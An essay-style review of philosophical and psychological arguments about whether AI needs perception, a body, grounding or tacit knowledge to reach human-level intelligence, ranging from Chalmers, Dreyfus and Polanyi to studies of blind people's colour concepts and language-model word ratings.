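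Language would fill some of these gaps. Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker/talker" that takes in and produces text but has no other senses. It could come to think about Obama by reading sentences about him, much as Putnam could talk about elms, and it could learn history and science from what others tell it. It still could not fully grasp red, just as Mary could not in a well-known thought experiment. She is a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

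Mary's case also bears on whether lacking a concept means lacking an ability. Chalmers suggests that if she reasoned perfectly, she could perhaps answer every question about red before she left the room, so seeing a tomato might give her a new concept but no new answers. A Mary with ordinary human limits might find some questions easier afterwards. The example distinguishes failing to grasp red fully from failing to answer questions about it. It can't show that a text-only model loses nothing, because the perfect Mary starts with complete information, which no real collection of text contains.

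In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers called himself "somewhat skeptical" that understanding requires senses and a body. He later concluded only that a lack of senses does not by itself show that a system cannot think, and he does not claim that language models think.

### Resisting the argument

A critic can dispute whether we have really conceived of a pure thinker. In the story, the computer is assumed to "judge" that one plus one is two, but Harnad asked what could make its internal states be about numbers at all. Chalmers answers that concepts like "two" and "and" get their content largely from their role in reasoning, so a state that plays the role of two in every calculation is a good candidate for meaning two. This explains less about concepts of physical objects, such as kettles, which is one reason a pure thinker's thoughts about the outside world would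 be so general.

Someone who finds the story coherent can still insist that thinking has a hidden essence and that the computer is doing something else. Chalmers calls this other activity "schminking" and answers that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks. His answer is hard to fault when the question is whether AI can surpass people, because a machine that produces a valid proof by schminking has still proved the theorem.

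The argument also begins with a being that already thinks and leaves out how it learned to. Engineers have to train a system on something, so someone could give up the sense-thought thesis and still hold that any workable way of building a highly capable machine requires a lot of information about the world. A being that knew only mathematics would surpass people at very little else.

### Concepts built from perception

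When Chalmers discusses strong concept empiricism, he has in mind the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, among others. In *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999), Barsalou argues that thinking about a cat reuses the brain systems that perceive cats. On his account, when you hear a cat purr, you attend to the sound, and your memory stores a record of part of the brain's activity. Many such records form a "simulator", which can partly re-create the experience when no cat is present. By combining simulators, people can think about scenes they have never witnessed. On the rival view, the brain translates what it perceives into "amodal" symbols, which don't resemble what they stand for, just as the word "chair" doesn't resemble a chair.

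If you read that a cup on Anna's desk contains pens and pencils, you know without being told that they are more or less upright and leaning against the rim, and that in a drawer they would lie flat. Barsalou argues that readers infer this by simulating the scene, and that an amodal system, which has no sensory representations, would miss the inference or need cumbersome logic to reach it. He also cites evidence that damage to the brain's visual system disrupts thinking about things people know mainly by sight, such as birds. In his account, logical reasoning also relies on simulation. A person told that a Macintosh computer always has a mouse imagines one with a mouse, and later expects a mouse on seeing a new Macintosh. This would explain why people reason better about familiar things than about abstract variables such as X and Y.

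Abstract ideas are harder for the theory to explain. Barsalou analyses several of them as simulations of events that include a person's inner states, but concedes that he has not shown that all abstract concepts can be analysed this way. Chalmers reads later research as showing that people use both perceptual and amodal representations (those not tied to any sense), and as strongly favouring amodal ones in areas such as mathematics.

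A machine's concepts need not be perceptual, even if every human concept is. Barsalou points out that many neural networks start from random weights, so their internal patterns have only an arbitrary relation to what they represent, which makes them amodal by his definition. Such networks differ from people on his account, but that doesn't stop them from working out how pens sit in a cup. Chalmers notes that Barsalou has allowed that AI systems might have amodal concepts.

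In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the book that launched the enactive view, Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argue that perception is an activity in which an animal's movements change what it senses and what it senses guides its next movement. In their view, thinking develops out of these loops. They cite an experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and let them into the light only in pairs. One kitten in each pair walked around, pulling the other in a small carriage. The two saw much the same things, but afterwards the riders bumped into objects and fell over edges as if they were blind.

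The riders had working eyes and plenty to look at, so the experiment is a problem for the view that passive input is enough if it is rich. But the experiment concerned using sight to steer a body, so it provides little evidence about arithmetic. The riders lacked control over what they saw, and a program can have that kind of control over its input without a body.

### Having something at stake

Another argument is that intelligence requires a living body because only a living thing has anything to lose. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) traces this argument to two theories. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things as systems that continually produce their own parts, and regarded living as a process of cognition. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that rational thought depends on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its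 internal state.

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described patients with damage to the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions in their own lives. He concluded that bodily feelings normally mark some options as good and others as bad, and that these patients had lost this guidance. The cases support his view that feeling matters to human judgement, but they also suggest that people can still solve many problems without it.

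Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and psychologist at the University of Cincinnati, applies the argument to language models. He says in Neuroscience News' *Why AI is Not Like Human Intelligence* that they "don't give a damn". Living beings care about the world because they have to survive in it, whereas a language model does not care whether what it says is true. Chemero accepts that AI is intelligent in the everyday sense. The paper he co-wrote concludes that language models cannot replace all scientific theories of cognition. That conclusion is about how people and models differ, and it does not limit what models can do.

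If caring contributes something unique to intelligence, it is probably the ability to decide what matters. A chess program doesn't need to care about the result because the rules determine who has won, but most situations in life have no rules that define success. An organism that must eat and stay warm has a built-in way to rank its options. But Ma and Narayanan argue that survival is just a very difficult, long-lasting goal, and that a different goal of similar difficulty could demand as much intelligence in a rich enough environment. They add that we can't infer that intelligence requires a living body just because every intelligent agent so far has been an organism.

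Their answer is persuasive about ability but less so about judgement, because a machine may achieve a badly chosen goal perfectly and never get any sign that the goal was a mistake.

### A world that need not be physical

Ma and Narayanan agree with supporters of embodiment that intelligence requires feedback from a world outside the system's symbols. But they think that world can be digital, and that the system doesn't need a body, even a simulated one. Others have proposed giving AI a simulated body in a simulated world. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, for example, recommends building models that perceive, speak and act in virtual worlds as a step toward conscious AI.

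Ma and Narayanan start from five published definitions of intelligence. In one, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In another, the psychologist David Wechsler defines it as the capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's environment. Ma and Narayanan argue that any agent that has motivation, can predict, understands causes and can learn from experience would satisfy all five.

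Motivation requires an agent to rank some states above others. Correlations between symbols don't make any state better than another, so the ranking has to come from elsewhere. Some argue that prediction needs no grounding, because language models predict human text extremely well from its statistics alone. Understanding causes takes interaction. Watching a street is enough to learn that umbrellas and rain go together, but opening an umbrella on a dry day shows that it doesn't bring rain. Learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes, which again depends on grounding, and a way to move toward better ones. Programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error learned this way without bodies.

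Ma and Narayanan give the example of an agent that runs on a server and works on the internet. It uses files as its memory and writes its own tools. A cooperative person sets its goals and does tasks it requests, such as getting past a website's check for bots, but contributes no ideas. If the goal is to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time, the agent might sell code repairs and small programs, then do more of whichever earns more. They argue that such an agent, if built as well as possible, could handle tasks as complex as the person can.

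The agent in the example is still connected to the physical world through its customers and its assistant, who have bodies. The example supports the claim that an agent can get all its feedback through a digital connection, but it doesn't show how well an agent would do if there were nothing physical at the other end.

Some critics say that digital environments carry too little information. Ma and Narayanan reply partly by citing the sampling theorem, under which regular samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if they are taken at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. A sound with nothing above 20,000 cycles a second therefore needs just over 40,000 samples a second. Digital form is thus no obstacle in itself, though the theorem can't guarantee that anyone recorded the right signal. Other critics say that a feel for physical things requires a body. Ma and Narayanan answer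 that intelligence does not require this feel and that a machine could in theory learn it from images and sound. They concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn it, and that AI will probably arise in an embodied form first.

Much of Ma and Narayanan's conclusion follows from their five definitions. None mentions a body, and they understand intelligence as mastery of the agent's own environment, so an agent on a server has nothing physical to master. A person who thinks human-level intelligence includes coping with an unfamiliar kitchen will reject that definition, and the argument gives them no reason to change their mind. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other interpretations of their terms could lead to other conclusions.

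Ma and Narayanan's claim that intelligence requires grounding is weaker than their claim that it doesn't require a body. Most people would call a system that proved deep theorems intelligent, even if it had no environment. Ma and Narayanan could reply that the rules of proof are an environment, since their examples of learning without a body include programs that discover mathematical algorithms. But if the rules of proof count as an environment, almost anything that reasons is grounded, and the requirement excludes very little. Their account of how causes are learned is also too strict, because people can learn that smoking causes cancer by reading about research that others did.

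### Learning from consequences

Ma and Narayanan count human ratings of a chatbot's answers as a form of grounding. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses the word more strictly, calling a reward grounded only if it depends on the effects of an action. Human feedback can still qualify. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the recipe after only reading it does not.

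A system trained on experts' ratings can't learn to prefer a method that the experts undervalue. Silver and Sutton say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance. They see a similar problem with imitating human thought. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event as the work of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might have explained it with Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by experimenting, and an agent with no contact with reality would become an "echo chamber" for what people already believe.

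Browning and LeCun made a related criticism of learning from language alone. Silver and Sutton, however, treat the limit as a reason to train machines differently, and predict that agents learning mainly from experience will become superhuman. These agents wouldn't need humanlike bodies and could act through computer interfaces, read environmental sensors, point a telescope or operate a robotic arm in a laboratory.

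Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as evidence. The program started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because the proving system can check a proof immediately. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this type excelled in simulations with precise rewards but did not progress to open-ended problems.

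They sketch a solution in which a neural network builds the reward from measurable signals to suit a user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture over time according to how satisfied the user is. The sketch doesn't address how long some signals take to arrive. An agent looking for ways to reduce global warming could test a plan in a simulation within hours, but it might take decades of measuring the atmosphere to find out whether the plan had worked.

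Sutton doubts that simulations can make up for this. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises the "big world hypothesis" that he and Khurram Javed defend. They hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, a self-contained digital environment will always leave something out, a problem that an agent with a digital connection to the real world would not have.

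Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) puts its value at $5 billion, which reflects investors' hopes rather than results. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still think that language models can achieve a great deal. The two approaches overlap, because developers already train language models using automatic checks on programs, which are grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's sense.

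Learning of this kind can also produce skills that no teacher had. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself. It discovered new strategies for chess and Go without needing anyone to describe them first, and those strategies changed how people play both games.

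## Can machines acquire skills that people cannot put into words?

AlphaZero learned to play Go well without anyone telling it how. People could not have told it everything, because strong players often see that a move is good without being able to say why. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that much of human ability is like this. He called it tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". If a computer can use only what people tell it, it cannot use tacit knowledge.

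Even ordinary speech depends on tacit knowledge. In *LLMs and practical knowledge* (2024), the philosopher Barry Smith points out that the letters "th" stand for one sound in "this" and another in "thing". English speakers choose the right one without effort, but few know there are two, let alone what rule they are following. Smith also describes Polanyi's example of trainee radiologists who hear an expert lecture on features of an X-ray that they can't yet see. They learn to see these features partly by hearing the expert's words, which make sense to them only as they begin to see. Polanyi concluded that skills like this pass from master to pupil through personal contact, which written rules can't replace.

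### Expertise without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea to attack AI research. He began in the early 1960s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published his best-known book on the subject, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. He was criticising symbolic AI, the main method of the time, in which programmers represented facts as symbols and wrote explicit rules for manipulating them.

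Dreyfus thought that this research rested on four assumptions, and that AI could not succeed unless at least one of them was true. The first two were that the brain works through something like on/off switches and that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information. The other two were that people can express all knowledge in formal terms and that the world consists of independent facts, each of which a symbol can stand for. Dreyfus complained that researchers treated these hypotheses as axioms.

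The assumption about knowledge matters most here, because a machine might match people without working the way they do. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, believed that a program could represent everything people know, however people store it. Dreyfus saw no reason to accept this, since so much of what people know is skill.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five levels that a learner passes through: beginner, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Someone learning to drive a manual car begins with a rule that ignores the situation, such as changing up at a certain speed. With practice, the learner starts to notice things the rule leaves out, such as the sound of the engine, and relies on rules less. The expert sizes up the road and changes gear, often without noticing. A programmer who asks an expert driver for the rules is therefore likely to get the beginner's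 version.

Adding rules doesn't solve the problem. A rule for hills needs another rule for when a hill is steep enough to matter, and that rule will have exceptions too. Dreyfus held that people avoid this regress because their goals, bodies and culture give them a background sense of what is relevant before they start to reason. He thought nobody could list this background for a computer because it doesn't consist of facts.

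According to Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because nobody can spell out the necessary skills as explicit instructions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Dreyfus was more careful about computers that speak our language. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer*, he called this "not in principle impossible" but doubted that the techniques of the day would ever come close. He could be right about those techniques even if a different method succeeds.

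### The representation problem

Denning's *Turing's Mistake*, a short book with a copyright date of 2027, updates the argument. The title refers to a belief that Alan Turing shared with other scientists in 1950, that human intelligence can exist without a body and could therefore arise in software. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that Denning thinks machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills such as playing the violin, and social and historical culture.

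He thinks the barrier is permanent because tacit knowledge resists the physical encoding a computer needs. He calls this the representation problem. People can store a description of a skilled performance as bits, he says, but "we do not know how to encode" the know-how behind it. We don't even know what to measure in the body to find it.

As evidence, Denning points to Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. Expert systems, programs that applied rules gathered from specialists, kept failing because they lacked facts so obvious that nobody had thought to include them. Cyc was an attempt to write those facts down. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, and Denning says even these didn't give expert systems enough common sense to be experts.

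He doesn't expect bigger language models to do better, arguing that scaling up neural networks will not give them the embodied knowledge that makes up a culture. In his account, what people say depends on assumptions from earlier conversations, which depend on still earlier ones, in a pattern he calls "endless and fractal". But children acquire a culture within a couple of decades, from a limited number of conversations, so if anything prevents machines from doing the same, it must be the embodied knowledge rather than the endless chain of assumptions.

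Denning argues that if people can't put a skill into words, no programmer can write it as rules, and that if no programmer can write it as rules, no machine can have it. Cyc's history and the Dreyfus brothers' account of expertise both support the first claim. Neither provides much evidence about the second, which fails if a machine can acquire a skill without anyone writing rules for it.

### Learning to recognise a face

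People recognise faces easily but can't explain how. In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (2021), a column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati recalls that attempts to program tasks like this from explicit knowledge failed. Machines got good at them only after the internet supplied many labelled examples to search for patterns.

Suppose engineers want a program to judge whether two photographs show the same person. They collect many photographs with names attached and build a neural network that turns each photograph into a vector of numbers. At first the weights are random and the vectors are useless. One common method then trains the network on three photographs at a time. Two of them, *a* and *p*, show the same person, and the third, *n*, shows someone else. If d(x, y) is the distance between the vectors for photographs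 x and y, the training program adjusts the weights so that, for as many such triples as possible,

d(a, p) + m < d(a, n)

where m is a fixed margin. In other words, two pictures of one person must end up closer together than pictures of different people, by at least m. After enough training the network can also compare people who appeared in none of the training photographs, so it has done more than memorise a list.

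No one explains how to recognise a face at any stage. The training requires only the names, which people can supply without knowing how they recognise anyone. For example, I can name a friend I see across the street even if I have no idea how I recognise her.

The skill ends up in the network's weights, which are numbers that a computer can store and copy. So a computer can encode a skill that nobody can state. Fenstermacher (2005), in *The Tyranny of Tacit Knowledge*, had already argued that knowledge we can't articulate may still have a formal representation. Denning conflates our not knowing how to encode a skill with a machine's inability to have it. With a trained network, nobody needs to know how to encode the skill, because training finds the weights.

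AlphaZero didn't need people to supply labels because it could learn from the results of its games against itself. But to learn a skill that people cannot put into words, a machine does need either a record of the skill in use or some way to tell success from failure. Denning's five kinds of tacit knowledge differ a good deal in how well they meet this requirement. A violinist's performance can be recorded, and listeners can say which of two recordings they prefer. A nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse may leave no record unless somebody writes down what she noticed and when.

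Before he wrote the book, Denning and his co-author Rousse asked in *Can Machines Be in Language?* (2024), also in Communications of the ACM, whether language models could infer our unspoken background from statistics. They thought it unlikely, because people are mostly unaware of their tacit knowledge and so can't write about it. But tacit knowledge can affect what people write even when they don't write about it. English speakers write "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though very few could give the rule for ordering adjectives. A model trained on their writing can pick up the rule.

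The same reasoning shows the limits of text, which contains plenty of evidence about how people choose words but much less about how hard they press a violin bow. Denning and Rousse say that people can demonstrate a performance skill but cannot break it down into bits. A camera and a few motion sensors do turn a demonstration into bits, although the recording may miss something important, such as the pressure of a finger. Many everyday physical tasks are also still hard for robots. These are reasons to expect slow progress on bodily skills, but they don't show that machines can't learn them.

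### An alien kind of skill

Denning expects neural networks to develop a machine tacit knowledge that people will not be able to understand, so that people and machines become "aliens across an uncrossable divide". On his account, then, a machine can have know-how that nobody can put into words, but lacks human know-how. This supports the claim that AI differs from human intelligence. It doesn't show that AI must be worse, because if being unable to understand the other's tacit knowledge is a shortcoming, people have it too.

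A skill that works differently from a human's can fail in ways that a human's would not. Kambhampati cites a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, that could mistake harmless moles for cancer when surgeons had made ink marks next to them. This is probably because doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, so ink and cancer often appeared together in the training pictures. Dermatologists know that ink isn't a symptom. Kambhampati concludes that developers should give machines the explicit knowledge people do have instead of making them rediscover everything from examples. He finds it perplexing that researchers trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube when simple rules govern the puzzle.

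Dreyfus had a related worry about neural networks. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the third edition of his book, he thought symbolic AI had failed so thoroughly that his critique had become "a view of a bygone period of history". He accepted that a network can learn without rules. But any set of examples is compatible with many generalisations, and he doubted that a network would settle on the ones people find natural unless it had human needs and a humanlike body.

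The melanoma system shows that the problem is real, but engineers could correct that particular error without giving the system a body, by adding pictures of harmless moles with ink beside them. Machines also do not always need to generalise as people do. AlphaZero played Go using ideas that did not come naturally to human players, and it won more games with them.

Dreyfus's worry has more force for skills that are judged by human reactions. A joke is funny only if people laugh, so a machine with an alien sense of humour would be bad at telling jokes. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, made a similar distinction. According to Lowney, he held that the irreducible part of tacit knowledge is collective, meaning that it belongs to a society rather than to one person's body. Engineers can train a model on people's reactions, but they have to keep doing so because tastes and manners change.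 Machines will therefore continue to depend on people in social matters, though this reason for dependence doesn't apply to mathematics or Go.

In *AI and Body Knowing*, Lowney (2026) calls recent progress in neural networks a strong validation of Polanyi's ideas about how knowing happens, and argues that the networks also better model how a body forms habits. Polanyi believed that tacit knowledge separated people from computers, which operate by explicit principles. If Lowney is right, Polanyi's theory of knowledge holds up better than his conclusion about machines, although Lowney thinks the theory still separates living systems from mechanical ones.

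### An argument from mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, agree with Dreyfus that symbolic AI was bound to fail, but they want a reason that covers neural networks and any software that anyone might invent later. They offer one with two parts. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run inside a computer. In more detail:

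1. AGI needs technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To write that software, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, and no such model of a complex system is possible.
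5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

This differs from the argument Simon reconstructed from Landgrebe and Smith's work, which is about how people cope with a complex world. Landgrebe and Smith have since said that argument is not the one in their book.

They list seven properties that distinguish a complex system from a merely complicated one. These include chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later, and "drivenness", in which a supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. The elements of a complex system and the ways they interact may also change over time. Smith counts every organism, every family and the New York Stock Exchange as complex, but not the solar system or a car. He says the Chernobyl power station was not a complex system in normal operation but became one when the power surge began in April 1986.

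Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics rules out AGI, not merely that AGI is beyond present technology. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine and to a program that could determine, for every program and input, whether the program would ever stop. They extend the conclusion to animals, saying that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches, thinks their argument sets a far higher standard than AI has to meet. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), he says that the aim is to create something functionally equivalent to a brain, not to recreate one. He treats a behaviour as a function f from inputs to outputs. One system *simulates* another's behaviour if it also computes f, by whatever method, and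 *emulates* the other only if it computes f in the same way, for example by following the same steps. A laptop simulates a child's long multiplication of whole numbers because it gets the same products, but it doesn't emulate the child, because its processor works in binary and never carries a ten. Rapaport argues that many AI researchers, if not most, want only simulation.

The face-recognition network is a small example in his favour, because its designers matched something the human brain does without having a predictive model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that recognising faces is one narrow task. They say the same of AlphaGo, whose success they call "a stunning achievement". But then the difficulty is getting from narrow skills to general ones, and the fact that nobody can model a brain doesn't settle that.

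Rapaport also denies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown a mathematical impossibility. He distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot", meaning that we currently know of no method for modelling complex systems, from a "Logical Cannot", meaning that no such method can exist. Mathematicians have proved a Logical Cannot for the program that would predict whether any given program stops, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They say that modelling complex systems would take a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and likens their argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

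Simon's *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023) distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another of the same kind. We may be unable to predict exactly where a hurricane now at sea will come ashore, yet we can still build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, the unpredictability of brains might prevent anyone from making a perfect digital copy of a given person, but AGI requires only a new system with human-level intelligence, which need not copy anyone or even be as complex as a person.

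Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for perfection. They hold that nobody can model any complex system well enough, at any level of exactness, and that this applies even to a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. When Rapaport asks what turbulence, one of their main examples, has to do with cognition, they answer that it occurs throughout the brain's blood vessels. That is true of brains, but it gives no reason to think that a machine needs turbulence, or an equation for it, to do what a brain does. Their argument still depends on the premise that emulation is the only way to do that.

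Smith has another argument that doesn't depend on this premise, and it is more troubling for the case for machine learning. The usual mathematical guarantees for learning from examples assume that the future will resemble the training data:

P_training(x, y) = P_future(x, y)

Here x is an input, y is the correct output, and P is how often the two occur together. Photographs of faces meet this condition fairly well, and positions in Go meet it better because the rules never change. Smith argues that complex systems don't meet it at all, because their behaviour has no regular distribution and so nobody can collect data that represents what they will do next. A machine that has to settle a dispute, run a company or command a special forces squadron would therefore have nothing reliable to learn from.

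However, people also have only past experience to learn from, and a manager's next crisis may be unlike any before it. If experience that doesn't represent the future is useless, she can't learn to manage either. If it is useful but unreliable, a machine can use it too, and the open question is which uses it better. People also cope badly with some complex systems. Simon notes that computer models, though flawed, are arguably our best tools for dealing with hurricanes. Landgrebe and Smith say that evolution has equipped us to handle constant change. That may explain why people need fewer examples than machines, but it doesn't show that an engineered system could never acquire a similar ability.

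Language is a difficult case for them. Their book, as Rapaport quotes it, treats mastery of language as "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI". Two years after its publication, Smith listed "language production and interpretation", along with championship-level chess and Go, among the few intellectual tasks at which narrow AI had already shown ability. In the same essay he describes speaking a language as a case of knowing how, so he grants that a machine has acquired at least one skill that the people who have it cannot fully explain. To keep his conclusion, he has to distinguish producing and interpreting language from mastering it. He does say that every conversation is a complex system, and that this is why callers who reach a chatbot look for a way to speak to a person.

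## What is missing from concepts learned through language alone?

Like language models, people born blind learn some of their concepts from what other people say. They have never seen red or watched anything sparkle, but they grow up hearing both words. Psychologists study blind people partly to find out how much of our knowledge of the visible world could have come from conversation. In the past few years, researchers have studied similar questions in language models, and the findings about people make those results easier to interpret.

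### Knowing about colour without seeing it

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) describes an experiment in which Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to rate how similar pairs of verbs are in meaning. The verbs included some for giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glimmer", and some for looking, such as "stare". The two groups gave extremely similar ratings.

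This doesn't show that the blind participants learned the verbs from language alone. Ostarek and Bottini point out that the ratings of these verbs depended mostly on intensity (a blaze is stronger than a twinkle) and steadiness (a glow is steadier than a flicker). Sounds vary in the same two ways, so a blind person could understand "flicker" partly through hearing.

Colour is a harder test because no other sense detects it. Blind adults still know that orange is closer to yellow than to green. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, adds that they know colours form a circle and can reason about cause and effect involving colour. They also link red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the contexts where colour words appear predict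 these associations in both blind and sighted people. Ordinary language therefore seems to carry much information about how colours relate to one another.

Sighted people's speech is an unreliable guide to the colours of particular things, probably because speakers leave out what they expect listeners to know already. We have more reason to mention a black sheep than a white one, so someone who learned only from our sentences might conclude that sheep are usually black. Kim and colleagues tested what people born blind know about the appearance of animals, and the participants did not seem to know which colours animals usually are. Results vary, though. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, note that the blind participants in studies like this all had some knowledge of colour, and that it sometimes equalled that of sighted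 participants.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood with 17 sighted people, all Dutch speakers. Participants heard 100 nouns, such as "squirrel", "trumpet" and "lemon", and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience each thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. For sight, the blind group's average was 4.09 and the sighted group's was 4.36. That difference could easily be due to chance, though with so few participants the study could have missed a small real one. For touch, the blind group gave reliably higher ratings, averaging 3.35 against 2.74.

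Speed and colleagues asked how "people" experience things because they assumed blind participants would otherwise always answer 0 for sight. The ratings therefore measure what participants know about human experience, not what they have experienced themselves. These ratings can't be used to test Chalmers's claim that a system without senses could not fully possess a concept such as red.

Children seem to find it harder to learn words for things they can't perceive. Campbell and colleagues matched each of 36 young children born blind with two sighted children who could say the same number of words. The blind children were less likely to say highly visual words such as "blue" and "see", and deaf children who signed were less likely to produce signs such as the one for "hear". But deaf adults can know a lot about sound. In a study that Campbell and colleagues cite, researchers presented sounds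 to deaf signers as vibrations, and the signers gave a description for 95% of them.

Blind and sighted people may also reach the same answer in different ways. Dutriaux and Bottini report that in sighted people, a brain area that processes colour also encodes how similar colours are. In blind people, researchers found this information only in areas associated with abstract knowledge. The difference is smaller for verbs. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that activity in part of the left temporal lobe distinguished kinds of verb, including those like "sparkle", equally well in both groups.

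### Helen Keller and the senses that remain

An illness left Helen Keller deaf and blind when she was 19 months old. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled words into her hand, and Keller later earned a university degree and wrote several books. Her life suggests that high intelligence does not require sight or hearing in particular.

Helen Keller's education tells us much less about learning from language alone than about learning without sight or hearing. In its best-known episode, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "water" into one of Keller's hands while water from a pump ran over the other, so Keller could feel what the word referred to as she learned it. Keller also had a body and her other senses, and she had been able to see and hear for her first year and a half.

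Ostarek and Bottini make the same point about people born without hands. These people generally understand hand actions as well as anyone else does, so understanding such actions doesn't require having performed them. But they have watched other people use their hands, and may rely on what they have seen. Such evidence can show that one sense or type of movement is unnecessary, but not that a person could manage without any senses or movement at all.

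The body may affect how blind people think about seeing. Dutriaux and Bottini had 25 blind and 25 sighted people memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", with their hands either resting on a table or held behind their backs. Both groups remembered phrases about manual actions less well with their hands behind their backs. For phrases about seeing, hand position affected only the blind group, who remembered them better with their hands behind their backs. Dutriaux and Bottini had predicted an effect only in the blind group, but in the opposite direction, on the theory that blind people "see" by handling things. The result suggests some connection between the hands and the idea of seeing, but it contradicts the theory the experiment was meant to test.

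Keller is a poor precedent for a text-only model because she had other senses to rely on and the model has none. For the same reason, a correct answer from the model to a question about colour is stronger evidence about what language contains than a correct answer from a blind person.

### Rating flowers and justice

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four models. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 contributors and the other with 3,500. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

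The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Six were about the senses, and five were about moving parts of the body, such as the hands or torso. The other seven were not directly about either, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine the thing is. When the researchers first asked the models how much "you" experience something, the models replied that they had no biological body. The researchers then changed the question to how much "human beings" experience it, much as Speed and colleagues had done for blind people.

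People disagree about how strongly a flower involves smell, so no model could match everyone. Xu and colleagues therefore calculated how closely ratings correlated between pairs of people who had rated the same words. (A correlation of 1 means that two raters put the words in exactly the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.) They then paired each run of each model with individual people in the same way. A model fell short of the human standard on a dimension if it agreed with people clearly less than people agreed with each other. They made this comparison once per model for each dimension.

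| What the rating was about | Comparisons with no reliable shortfall, all four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the senses nor movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| The senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models did worse on sensory dimensions and worse still on motor ones. GPT-4 produced all six good results on these dimensions, so the other three models fell short of people on every one.

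A model with "no reliable shortfall" may still be worse than a person, because a test can miss a small shortfall. Xu and colleagues had only 105 pairs of people for each sensory dimension and 196 for each motor dimension, compared with 22,730 for each of the others. Shortfalls were therefore easier to miss on the sensory and motor dimensions, but the tests still found many there, so the difference between the domains is probably real.

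The test is in one respect easier for a model than it looks, because a model trained on text by many people may give something close to the average opinion, and an average usually agrees with individuals better than they agree with each other. This may be why GPT-4's answers about sight, touch and hand movements matched individual people's answers even more closely than those people's answers matched each other.

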